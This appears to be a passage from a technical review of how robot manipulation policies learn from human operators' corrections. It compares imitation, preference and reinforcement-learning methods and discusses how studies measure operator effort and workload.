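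Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of the learning method from the effect of when people stepped in. "Early" corrections came from operators who wore the headset and took over before an error, and "late" ones came from operators who watched the robot without the headset. Each policy learned from five episodes, and the mixed data had two early episodes and three late ones. The figures are success rates over 25 trials.

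| Learning method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Cloning | Late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Cloning | Early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Cloning | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preferences | Late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preferences | Early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
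| Preferences | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Adding the rejected predictions raised average success from 40% to 54% when the operator stepped in before the error, but it seems to have done slightly more harm than good when the corrections came late.

The mixed data were the best for cloning but by far the worst for preference learning. Preference training on them left the policy less successful than the base policy on three of the four tasks. On every task, the policy also succeeded less often than it did with either kind of correction alone, so one unlucky set of trials can't explain the result. Jiang and colleagues don't offer a cause.

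One possible explanation is that the two kinds of episode conflict. In a late correction, the operator often backs the robot away from an error, so the preference pair ranks the retreat above the policy's forward motion. An early correction at nearly the same place favours a forward motion. A diffusion policy that clones both corrections can learn both motions, but the preference loss also pushes the policy away from the rejected forward motions, some of which may resemble those favoured in the early episodes. Nobody has tested this explanation.

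The collapse matters in practice because real operators will notice some errors early and others late. Cloning the mixed corrections averaged 52%, almost as good as the best preference result, and didn't require the operator to catch every error in advance.

PHIL also did well with a pretrained vision-language-action model, averaging 76.9% against 57.8% for HG-DAgger, but that comparison changed both the timing and the learning method. If the human's action is better only 52% to 70% of the time, as *Q-OIL* found, a method that always prefers it will rank many pairs backwards. PHIL may make fewer of these errors because it compares 1.5 seconds of motion instead of single actions, and its operators could see what they were rejecting.

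### Pushes that change more than the person meant

Even when the system knows exactly how the operator moved the robot, part of the movement may be unintentional. A person who pushes a robot arm down to bring a coffee cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) studied robots that learn from such pushes while they work.

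Their robot, like Jin and colleagues', plans its motion from a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the path, the height above the table and the angle of the cup. The person's pushes teach it the weights. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. It treats the bent path as the one the person would have preferred and updates the weights:

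new weights = old weights + step size × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

The robot then plans the whole motion again, so a push near one obstacle can also change how it passes the next one.

In a first study, ten people corrected a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. They compared this robot, which learned from their pushes, with one that yielded and then sprang back to its old path, much as Xu and colleagues' arm does. They pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but didn't find it any more predictable.

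In each of those tasks, the robot had only one weight to learn. When it has several, unintended changes also affect what it learns. Suppose a push changes the height feature by 0.3 and, unintentionally, the angle feature by 0.1. The rule above changes both weights, so the robot also learns to tilt the cup. Losey and colleagues instead assume that people mean to correct one thing at a time. The robot finds the feature that changed most, here the height, and updates only that weight. A push at the next moment can update a different one.

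They first compared the two rules in simulation, with a scripted person who wanted the cup lower. When this person's corrections were perfect, the rules gave identical results. When the corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards the person's body, the person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated all the weights at once, and 3.56 if it updated one at a time. Many of the extra corrections were needed to undo what the robot had learned by accident.

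The team then ran a study with twelve people, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. Everyone used both rules on two tasks. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also carried it at the wrong angle. The researchers chose the correct motion and showed it to the participants beforehand, along with the robot's initial motion. Participants were also told which rule the robot was using.

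When both features were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the correct ones. On both tasks, the robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo mistakes. But the two rules didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, or in the overall quality of the robot's motion while it was learning.

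When only the height was wrong, updating one weight at a time made the robot better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but the height it learned was less accurate than if it had updated both weights. This is surprising, because a task with one error should have suited a rule that assumes one correction at a time. A likely reason is that the rule keeps only the largest change. Whenever an accidental tilt was larger than the intended change in height, the robot ignored the height at that step, while the other rule would have learned something about both.

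The method also depends on a short list of features given to the robot in advance. If someone pushes the arm away from an object that no feature describes, the robot will attribute the push to whichever feature happens to change. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even a robot that tracks uncertainty makes this mistake, because it assumes that one of its explanations is correct. Their robot learns less from a push that none of its known objectives explains well.

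Most of the policies described earlier have no list of features, so an accidental tilt becomes part of the training label. Their designers can still limit which parts of the motion a correction can affect. A takeover with a leader arm records every joint, including any the operator moved carelessly. With BlenDAgger's separate weights, an operator who only steers sideways leaves the wrist to the policy. Singh and colleagues' operators can't control the gripper, so they can't spoil a good grasp by accident.

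## Using task reward to judge corrections

A policy that copies a correction also copies any accidental tilt in it. Training on preference pairs doesn't avoid this, because the operator's action is still labeled as the better one. Another approach treats the correction as a hint about what to try, and uses reinforcement learning to determine how closely the robot should follow it, based on whether the task succeeds or fails.

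### Learning from outcomes

In most of these systems, the robot receives a reward when it completes the task and little or nothing before that. The learning algorithm therefore has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit. It does this with a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The most useful form, Q, scores an action by the reward to expect if the robot takes that action and then follows its policy. (Here higher scores are better, the reverse of the Q in Expert Intervention Learning.)

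Training favours quick solutions because later rewards count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward of 10 by 0.97, success 20 steps away is worth 5.4 and success 40 steps away is worth 3.0.

The algorithm keeps past steps in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. Each entry contains a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. Training moves the score of that action towards

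reward + 0.97 × Q(next situation, the policy's next action)

Success at the end of the task therefore gradually raises the scores of the steps that led to it. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest scores.

The formula is the same whether the robot or the operator chose the stored action. Such updates are off-policy, meaning they can use actions the current policy would not have taken. Reward can correct an operator's mistakes, but only through further attempts. Suppose the operator moves the card over the slot but tilts it slightly. If the card jams, both movements get a low score. If it goes in, the tilt gets credit too, until the robot happens to try the same move without it and gets the card in sooner or more reliably.

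### HIL-SERL: takeovers as experience

The best-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). The operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer. A second buffer stores what happens during training. As the robot practises, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse when it gets stuck or is about to fail. Steps the operator controls go into both buffers, while steps the policy chooses go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its samples from each buffer.

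This gives human steps extra weight. Suppose there are 2,000 steps in the demonstration buffer and 10,000 in the other buffer. In a batch of 256, a takeover step appears 128/2,000 + 128/10,000 times on average, or about 0.077, which is six times as often as a step the policy chose. HIL-SERL doesn't favour human steps in any other way. Nothing in its training pulls the policy towards the operator's action, which gets a high score only if it leads to good results.

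The tasks included inserting a memory module, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all of them, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though learning to fit a timing belt took six. Policies trained by imitation averaged 49.7%. Most of these were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. The imitation policies were also slower, averaging 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

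The harder tasks needed corrections. When the team replaced corrections with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory module and to zero on fitting a car dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for flipping.

Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long takeovers that end in success, because these make Q estimates too high, especially early in training. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which ordinary updates after a successful episode also credit the poor actions that made the operator step in. Its method identifies the stretches containing those actions and corrects their credit, which raised average success by 24.5% across five real tasks.

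### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

An operator who takes over is also judging that something was going wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses that judgement as the only reward. The last step before a takeover gets −1, and every other step gets 0. The robot receives no information about whether it finished the task and learns only to avoid being interrupted. The operator's own actions get no special credit, so an operator can be bad at the task as long as they can tell when the robot is doing it badly.

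In one simulated test, a scripted expert supervised a walking robot, although the expert itself could walk only about 20% as well as a good reference policy. The robot reached 103% of the reference score with RLIF and 12% with HG-DAgger. When the same expert stepped in at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 19%, so its success clearly depended on when the expert stepped in. But a separate value function determined that timing, and it was much better than the expert's walking. With a human operator, a real robot using RLIF took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

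Most people's timing is probably less precise than the scripted expert's. *Q-OIL* found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled for a while, so the real error may come well before the step that RLIF penalises. *GAINS* (2026) adds that people interrupt similar behaviour at different moments, because they react slowly or judge it differently, which makes the penalty noisy.

In *Q-OIL*, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, while HG-DAgger made some progress. That is few steps for learning by trial and error, so the result mainly shows that the two reward-based methods start slowly.

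*Q-OIL*'s own method did best. It gives every human step a small bonus, which encourages the robot to try similar actions. With a single Q-function, updates would pass this bonus back to the steps before the takeover, rewarding the robot for getting into trouble. The method therefore trains one Q-function on task reward alone. A second adds the bonus but takes its estimate of future reward from the first. The policy follows the second. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence.

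The team also used this method to improve a vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket. The robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, while a version with the same copying term but no bonus never completed the task.

### ARC: the human says when and where, reward says how much

Singh and colleagues designed Adaptive Residual Correction, or ARC, for policies that fail only in a short, precise part of a task. An operator nudges the robot during 8 to 10 runs per task, and those nudges determine when the robot may experiment later and in which directions. The robot then executes

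p + g·r

where p and r come from the frozen base policy and the residual policy, as before, and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1.

The team trained the gate to recognise the five steps before each nudge, using steps far from any nudge as negative examples and leaving out the steps during nudges. It trained a second gate on the steps during nudges. In ten uncorrected runs of the base policy, the first gate opened in every run and the second never opened.

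This is likely because the operator has already moved the arm once a nudge is under way. In the slot example, a gate trained on steps during the nudge would learn to recognise a gripper moving to the right, which the base policy never does alone. The policy reaches the steps before a nudge by itself, so they will occur again when no operator is present.

A gate can open in every run and still miss the right moments. In recordings the team kept out of training, the marker task's gate anticipated 17 of 36 nudges. It was selective, though, and was open for only 8.5% of the steps during practice, compared with 21.3% for the cup task's gate.

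The directions are the few combinations of joint movements that make up nearly all of the nudges. There are three for stacking trays and two each for the marker and the cups. Standard methods for finding such combinations subtract the average first, but ARC doesn't. If the operator had always moved the gripper 4 mm to the right, subtracting the average would erase the most important direction.

The robot then practises for two rounds without human corrections. In each run it picks one direction, forwards or backwards, and adds an offset along it whenever the gate is open. Typical nudges along that direction determine the offset's size, which stays constant for the whole run so that its effect is easier to detect. ARC takes the timing and possible directions of corrections from the operator, but the residual policy learns from the rewards how far to move along each direction. The nudges themselves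 never enter the replay buffer.

The table gives successes out of 12 trials:

| Task | Base policy | Copying the nudges | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Fit a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stack cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Mean success | 33.3% | 30.6% | 75.0% |

If ARC made no difference, a gain as large as the one on trays or cups would occur about once in 27 comparisons. The marker gain could easily be chance. ARC's lead over copying is convincing on trays, weaker on cups, and negligible on the marker (7 against 5).

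The comparison with copying also changes three things at once and keeps only the gate the same. The copying policy imitated the nudges instead of learning from reward, could move all seven joints instead of using two or three directions, and had no practice rounds.

Singh and colleagues also trained a copying policy with ARC's directions and size limits. They compared its outputs with ARC's but did not report its success rate. On the same 2,499 steps, the largest movement of any joint was typically 0.52° with copying and 0.14° with ARC. When trivial corrections were excluded, the two policies moved the same way along the main direction only 38% of the time.

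Reward training therefore often reversed the human's corrections rather than just shrinking them. This may be because the gate opens before a person would have acted, when a different and smaller movement is enough. The reversals also make it less clear how much the human's choice of directions helped. Running the same practice along random directions, or with all seven joints, would show this, but the team reports no such test.

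*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) also adds corrections to a frozen policy, but it stores the nudged steps in both buffers, as HIL-SERL does with takeovers. After 40 to 90 minutes of training, success rates at placing and inserting plugs rose from between 50% and 80% to over 90%. Neither study tested the other's use of nudges, so it isn't clear whether keeping nudged steps out of the buffer helps.

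### Res-HIL: copying and reward together

*Res-HIL* found copying the operator's corrections indispensable, although ARC's results might suggest that it is a mistake. *Res-HIL* uses full takeovers and calculates the correction to copy in the same way as residual policies trained by imitation. The residual policy is trained to choose actions with a high Q, stay close to the operator's correction where there is one, and keep its own corrections small. Its output starts at exactly zero, so at first the robot behaves just like the base policy.

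The last three steps before a takeover also get penalties of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, with the largest closest to the takeover. Only the first two takeovers in an episode trigger penalties, and success is worth 10, so the penalties can't outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

The team repeated each training run three times and tested every policy from 50 starting positions. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 minutes for the other tasks. HIL-SERL started from the same 20 demonstrations but had to learn the whole task.

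| Task | Base policy | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, 10 minutes | Res-HIL, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert peg, easy | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert peg, hard | 28% | 94% | 64% | 96% |
| Insert vent lid | 44% | 84% | 50% | 100% |
| Route cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 66% | 88% |
| Route cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 92% | 100% |

The cable tasks show the value of starting from a base policy. The robot has to route the cable around an obstacle before plugging it in, and HIL-SERL never learned the whole sequence. But a base policy and takeovers weren't enough by themselves, because a simpler version without the copying term, the penalties or the zero start ended up performing worse than the base policy on every task.

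The team then tested the method on the easy peg with one part removed at a time. The full method reached 100% after 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Without copying, it reached only 20%, worse than the base policy.

This is consistent with ARC. The policy that failed in ARC's experiments copied without a reward to correct it, while the version of Res-HIL that failed had a reward but nothing to copy. ARC may have worked without copying because its robot had to search only two or three directions, during a small part of each run. A robot that explores more widely seems to need the operator's actions as a starting point.

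### SiLRI: copying people only where they are consistent

Res-HIL gives copying the same weight in every situation. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) present SiLRI, which sets the weight separately for each situation. They noticed that people hanging a decorative knot on a hook pick it up in much the same way each time, but vary their movements more in the parts that need precision. SiLRI copies people closely where they are consistent and relies more on reward where they are not.

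One network learns to predict the operator's average action in each situation and its spread, σ. Actions run from −1 to 1, and the policy may differ from the average by a squared distance of up to 6σ + 0.1. A spread of 0.05 allows 0.4, while a spread of 0.3 allows 1.9. Another network sets a weight, λ, which grows while the policy is outside this limit and shrinks towards zero while it is inside. The policy is trained to minimise

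(−Q + λ × squared distance from the operator's average) / (λ + 1)

At λ = 3, copying has three times the weight of the task reward, and at λ = 0 it has none. When the robot was learning to open a cabinet, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3, so copying counted for more than the reward early on but less later.

The weakness of this rule is that consistency isn't the same as skill. An operator who always stops 1 mm short of the slot has a small spread, so SiLRI would hold the policy close to that error. An operator who uses two good routes around an obstacle has a large spread, even though either route would be worth copying.

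Zhao, Jin and colleagues trained SiLRI on eight real tasks and tested its robustness on four of them, with 15 trials per task. In half the tests, they moved the object while the robot was working. These are the average success rates:

| Method | Object left alone | Object moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 72% | 22% |
| HIL-SERL | 42% | 20% |
| SiLRI | 88% | 68% |

HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL when nobody moved the object, the reverse of what HIL-SERL's developers found. The SiLRI team attributes HG-DAgger's strong start to the larger workspace. Objects could be up to 30 cm from their usual place, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could rotate freely. A robot that learns by trial and error therefore has much more to explore, so HIL-SERL's perfect scores may not carry over to less confined tasks.

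Later in training on the knot task, the success rate of HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, fell to 40% as imperfect corrections accumulated, while SiLRI held steady at 100% after an hour. The team also had a skilled and an unskilled operator each train policies to push a T-shaped block. After 50 to 60 minutes, SiLRI averaged about 74%, with little difference between the two operators, while HG-DAgger reached 63% but varied far more. With one training run per operator, this is only weak evidence that SiLRI tolerates poor corrections better.

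### Rewards, resets and failures

All these methods except RLIF need a way to tell whether the robot has succeeded. For each task, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. It was usually more than 95% accurate, but when a classifier checks every step, even a low error rate can make a false success likely during a long attempt. With an independent 1% chance of a false success at each step, a 100-step attempt would have a 63% chance of at least one. Zhao, Jin and colleagues therefore had the operator correct the classifier with a foot pedal and kept retraining it. Liu and colleagues had a person judge each attempt, because the camera couldn't always show whether a plug was fully in.

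The robot can also earn the reward in a way nobody wanted. In *Res-HIL*'s lid task, one edge has to go in before the other to avoid damaging the parts, but HIL-SERL's policy sometimes pushed the lid straight through. The team counted those trials as failures, which lowered the policy's score from 100% to 84%.

After every attempt, someone or something has to put the objects back. HIL-SERL used a scripted motion for some tasks and a person for others. On Q-OIL's real robot, the operator reset every episode by hand.

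The operator also has to let the robot fail. In a procedure by Zhao, Jin and colleagues, the operator completes the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot continue after a serious mistake until time runs out. If the same mistake happens twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier the next time. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The operator therefore spends much of their time watching failures they could have prevented.

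Some failures are dangerous, and a person who can intervene can prevent some of them. In an hour of training on plug insertion, Liu and colleagues counted 15 emergency stops when the robot explored alone and two when a person could intervene. However, the person has to watch the robot continuously. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect unproductive exploration and guide the robot back. This reduced human interventions by 57% compared with existing methods and raised average success by 8.6%.

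## How operator effort is measured

UniIntervene's 57% cut in human interventions could mean fewer takeovers, shorter ones, or fewer episodes with any takeover. For a later version, UniIntervene++, Deng and colleagues count the steps under human control. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) count the episodes in which a person takes over. If an operator takes over for one second in every one-minute episode, the intervention rate is under 2% by steps and 100% by episodes.

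### Counts, times and sizes

The simplest measures need only the robot's log, a clock and sometimes a force sensor.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of interventions | Count the times the operator starts a correction | How long and how hard each one was |
| Share of time under human control | Correction steps divided by all steps | Watching; it also falls if the robot just gets slower |
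| Total correction time | Correction steps divided by steps per second | Watching, and how demanding each second was |
| Size of input | Add up the operator's input over all steps | Concentration |
| Force or work by hand | Force × time, or force × distance | Mental effort |
| Completion time | Time from start to success | Who did the work, and often the failed attempts |
| Total attended time | Watching + correcting + resetting | How closely the operator had to attend |

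Even a simple count of interventions depends on how an intervention is defined. Smith and colleagues count every unbroken run of steps with some operator input, so an operator who briefly lets go of the controller during a correction has made two interventions. Ai and colleagues set a half-second minimum, so they would count neither if both were shorter than that.

The share of time an operator spends in control depends on how a study averages it. If a 10-second episode contains 5 seconds of takeover and a 90-second episode contains none, the average of the two shares is 25%, but the operator controlled the robot for only 5% of the total time. Ai and colleagues average the episodes' shares in their eight-task results and use the share of total time in their study of three operators, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

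Input size is hard to compare across modes. In the card-and-slot example, a nudge totals 4 mm, but a takeover's total also includes the descent, and a blend's total includes the operator's exaggeration.

When the operator pushes on the arm itself, force is the obvious measure, but mechanical work summarizes it poorly because it leaves out the effort of holding the arm in place. Moving Xu and colleagues' arm 5 mm off its path takes about 0.0125 joules of work, and holding it there takes none, even though it tires the hand. Multiplying force by time includes that effort. Holding a force of 5 newtons for 10 seconds gives 50 newton-seconds, twice as much as holding it for 5 seconds.

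Total attended time is the measure closest to what an employer would pay for. An operator who has to watch continuously attends the whole session in every mode, so a mode saves time only by making sessions shorter or fewer. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık try to remove the need for continuous watching. Their system uses a model to estimate the robot's progress from camera images and alerts a person when progress drops or stalls. The person can do something else between alerts, but a failure may go on for several seconds before an alert.

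### How the ranking of two modes can flip

These measures don't compare the modes fairly, because a second of correction takes more effort in some modes than in others. A long nudge may need only light pressure on a handle, while a brief takeover can require full attention. Directional advice involves many key presses, so it can seem to take a lot of effort when corrections are counted but little when they are timed.

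The numbers in the next table are invented. An operator corrects the same error in two separate attempts at a task, using a single steady nudge in one and two short takeovers in the other, where the policy drifts again after the first takeover.

| Measure | Nudge | Takeover | Which looks easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of corrections | 1 | 2 | Nudge |
| Total correction time | 15 s | 8 s | Takeover |
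| Episode length, watched throughout | 60 s | 50 s | Takeover |
| Share of time spent correcting | 25% | 16% | Takeover |
| Distance the hand moves | 4 mm | 120 mm | Nudge |

Someone who reported only one row could truthfully conclude that either mode was easier.

### LazyDAgger's cost for each switch

One way to combine these measures is to add up the operator's time and include a cost for every change of control. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on the operator as

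B = L × C + D

C is the number of times control switches during an episode, in either direction. D is the number of actions the operator performs. L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. A switch takes time because the operator has to stop other work, take control and understand the situation.

If the operator takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20L + 20, where L is the length of a switch measured in actions. If they take over twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20. The robot receives 20 human actions either way, but when a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 120 for the ten short takeovers and 40 for the two long ones.

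In the invented episode, the operator's effort in seconds is 2L + 15 for the nudge and 4L + 8 for the takeovers, where L is the time each switch takes. The two are equal when L is 3.5 seconds. The takeovers require less effort (12 seconds against 17) from an operator who is already holding the controller and can switch in one second. The nudge requires less (55 against 88) from an operator who needs 20 seconds to walk over from another job.

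Hoque and colleagues report this break-even value for each of their experiments comparing LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger, an earlier method that switches control more often. In ten trials of smoothing, aligning and folding cloth on a real robot, SafeDAgger used 53 switches and 34 human actions, while LazyDAgger used 21 switches and 43 human actions. The burdens are equal at L = 0.28, so LazyDAgger's was lower if a switch took more than about a quarter as long as one action. In three simulated walking and running tasks, the break-even value ranged from 0 to 7.6, so LazyDAgger sometimes had the lower burden only if switches were slow.

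The formula suits a robot that calls for help while the operator does other work. If the operator watches the whole time, it leaves out most of the time they spend. It also treats all actions as equally demanding, so 15 seconds of light pressure counts as more effort than 8 seconds of threading a connector into a socket.

Counting only the switches is a worse measure, because the count can be low when the expert never gives control back. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) combined LazyDAgger with a minimum time under expert control. On a simulated running task, the expert took over once per episode and kept control, so there was just one switch. The policy also learned poorly.

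### Return on human effort

An operator can always reduce their effort by letting the robot fail. Return on human effort, or ROHE, therefore divides what the robots achieve by the help they receive. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, introduced it for a few people supervising many robots:

ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

There are M people and N robots, and each completed task earns a reward of 1. Human time includes remote control and resets by hand. The denominator adds 1 to human time to avoid division by zero when nobody helps. The full definition averages this ratio over many runs.

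Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots, which complete 500 tasks with 4,900 steps of human help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues count human time in hundreds of steps, so the return on human effort (ROHE) is 0.1 × 500 / (1 + 49), or 1.0. Counting single steps would give about 0.01, so a ROHE value is hard to interpret without knowing the unit of time.

The ratio is also unstable when human time is close to zero. In one simulated task, a rule for allocating help scored well early on, apparently because it requested almost no help, even though the robots completed very few tasks. The ratio leaves out the time people need to grasp each robot's situation and move between robots, which LazyDAgger's formula was meant to include.

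Later studies kept the name but changed the calculation. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapted it to a single robot:

success rate / (1 + H/T)

The paper defines H as the total number of human interventions and T as the total number of time steps. By that definition, two interventions in 400 steps give an H/T of 0.005, so human help would hardly affect the score. The formula makes more sense if H counts the steps under human control.

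Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık use the same formula, but their H/T is the share of episodes in which the expert steps in. This fits their procedure, in which an expert who steps in keeps control until the episode ends. On the real robot, they calculated ROHE from test runs of the policy. When the system called for help, an annotator judged whether an expert could still have rescued the attempt and, if so, counted it as a success. The score therefore does not measure how long or how hard anyone worked.

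When H/T is a share, the score can never fall below half the success rate. A robot that completes every task but gets help in half of its episodes scores 0.67, the same as a robot that completes 70% of its tasks and gets help in one episode out of 20. If both attempts in the invented example succeed, the nudge scores 0.80 and the takeovers 0.86 when H/T is measured as a share of time, but both score 0.50 when it is measured as a share of episodes.

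### NASA-TLX, weighted and raw

Researchers can't tell from a robot's log how demanding a correction felt, so they also use questionnaires. *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024) describes NASA-TLX as the predominant one in studies of robot teleoperation. Hart and Staveland published it in 1988, dividing workload into mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (feeling rushed), performance, effort and frustration. People rate each one after the task, often from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from perfect to failed, so a higher number means a heavier load on all six scales.

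In the original, weighted version, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one that mattered more for the task. There are 15 pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, and the final score is

sum of (weight × rating) / 15

The raw version drops the weights and takes the plain average of the six ratings.

The choice between raw and weighted scores can change how two modes compare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator rates takeovers at 70 for mental demand and 20 for physical demand, and nudges at 20 for mental demand and 70 for physical demand. Both modes get 30 for temporal demand, 40 for performance, 60 for effort and 50 for frustration. The raw score is 45 for both. If the weights are 5 for mental demand, 4 for effort, 3 for performance, 2 for frustration, 1 for temporal demand and 0 for physical demand, the weighted scores are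 56 for takeovers and 39 for nudges.

Such large differences seem to be unusual. *Just Like This* (2026) uses the raw version because the two scores correlate closely, though *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that they can diverge in specific cases. Hart considers the weighted version more sensitive, according to *Cognitive Load and Productivity Implications in Human-Chatbot Interaction* (2021). Publishing all six ratings mostly avoids the problem because readers can see where a difference comes from.

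Weighting doesn't fix the questionnaire's other weaknesses. People usually fill it in from memory. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) mentions suspicions that researchers use it partly out of habit. The physical demand scale refers to whole-body effort, so it may miss the strain of gripping a handle. *Just Like This* therefore adds a separate rating for tiredness in the arm and hand.

People may also change what they mean by a rating when the control method changes. *Towards Intuitive HMI for UAV Control* (2023), a paper on flying drones, gives this as a reason to use the raw score, which leaves out the weights. But the raw score is an average of the same ratings, so it has the same problem.

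In a correction study, it can also be unclear what people are rating. Someone who reports high frustration may be annoyed by the policy's mistakes, the headset or the correction mode. *Advancing NASA-TLX* (2024) offers a partial solution for virtual and augmented reality, with separate ratings for the task and the technology.

### Testing for spare attention

A more direct test is to give the operator a second job and see whether performance on either task drops. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, asked 16 people wearing virtual-reality headsets to move rocks with a simulated arm on a lunar rover. Participants steered the arm with a joystick in half the trials. In the rest, they looked at a rock or a target location and pressed a button, and the robot carried out the movement itself. Neither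 method corrects a learned policy, but the same test would work for corrections.

In a third of the trials, participants only moved rocks. In another third, they also heard a routine "connection test" every 8 to 15 seconds and pressed a button to acknowledge it. In the rest, they heard either "temperature high" or "oxygen low" and had to press the matching button. Because the alerts were spoken, participants didn't have to look away from the arm. Everyone practised first, then did all 12 combinations of control method, placement difficulty and alert type in a balanced order.

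He and colleagues calculated the cost of the second job as

(time with alerts − time without alerts) / time without alerts

| Placement | Alerts | Joystick | Gaze and button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | Routine | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Coarse | Emergency | 20.2% | 7.1% |
| Precise | Routine | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| Precise | Emergency | 2.7% | 1.2% |

Overall, the alerts slowed people more when they used the joystick, but there was no clear difference in how quickly or accurately they answered. None of the four differences was individually significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 2.7% is odd because the harder alerts should not have slowed people less than the routine ones, so the individual averages are probably noisy.

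A percentage is a sensible measure here. Each rock took about 48 seconds with the joystick and 18 with gaze, so joystick users heard more alerts per rock. If every alert added one second, the percentages would be about equal, but the joystick would look worse in seconds.

A small slowdown in this test doesn't prove that gaze users had attention to spare, because the robot could carry on while they stopped to answer an alert. A policy would also keep moving while its operator answered an alert, so a correction study would have to record late corrections and missed errors as well. Accuracy also matters. In precise placement, participants successfully placed 93.8% of the rocks with the joystick and 87.5% with gaze.

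The raw NASA-TLX scores were consistent with the slowdown, at 32.5 for the joystick and 18.3 for gaze. But people gave one set of ratings per method after finishing all 12 trials, so the scores can't show how the alerts affected workload.

### Eye movements and the sense of control

Physiological measures can record continuously without giving the operator a second task. In a study by He and colleagues, participants using a joystick shifted their gaze between the rock, the gripper and the platform about 50 times a minute, compared with 28 times when they used gaze control. They looked at the gripper 32% of the time with the joystick and 8% with gaze control. The researchers caution that where people look doesn't by itself show how hard they are working. Gaze control also requires people to look at their targets, so some of the difference comes from the method itself.

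Eye measures can also respond differently to different kinds of difficulty. In an earlier study of a simulated space-station arm, cited by He and colleagues, time pressure increased pupil activity and lengthened the longest fixations, while a communication delay shortened the average fixation. For an operator pushing on a handle, sensors that record muscle activity might be more useful because they would register a steady push even when the arm didn't move.

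An operator may find a mode easy but feel that the robot is ignoring them, so some researchers ask about control separately. They usually have people rate several statements per topic on a seven-point scale. Smith and colleagues asked about four topics, none quite the same as feeling in control: whether people knew when to correct the robot, were willing to intervene, got help from the robot while correcting it, and found the motion smooth.

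Smith and colleagues also used Cronbach's alpha to check whether people answered the statements on each topic consistently. Values above about 0.7 are usually considered acceptable. Alpha was between 0.77 and 0.83 for three of the topics but only 0.48 for help from the robot, so the answers on that topic are hard to interpret. The delay before the robot follows the operator's command is an objective alternative to these ratings. But control and effort are separate. Javdani and colleagues' participants felt more in control with the method that made them use the joystick more.

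### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would start every mode from the same base policy and continue until the trained policy reached the same success rate without help. A mode that takes twice as much effort per episode still takes less effort overall if the policy needs only a third as many episodes. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the whole process of teaching a robot a new task, until the robot repeatedly meets a stated standard. It also distinguishes elapsed time, human labour, robot time and resets, because a method can save one and use more of another.

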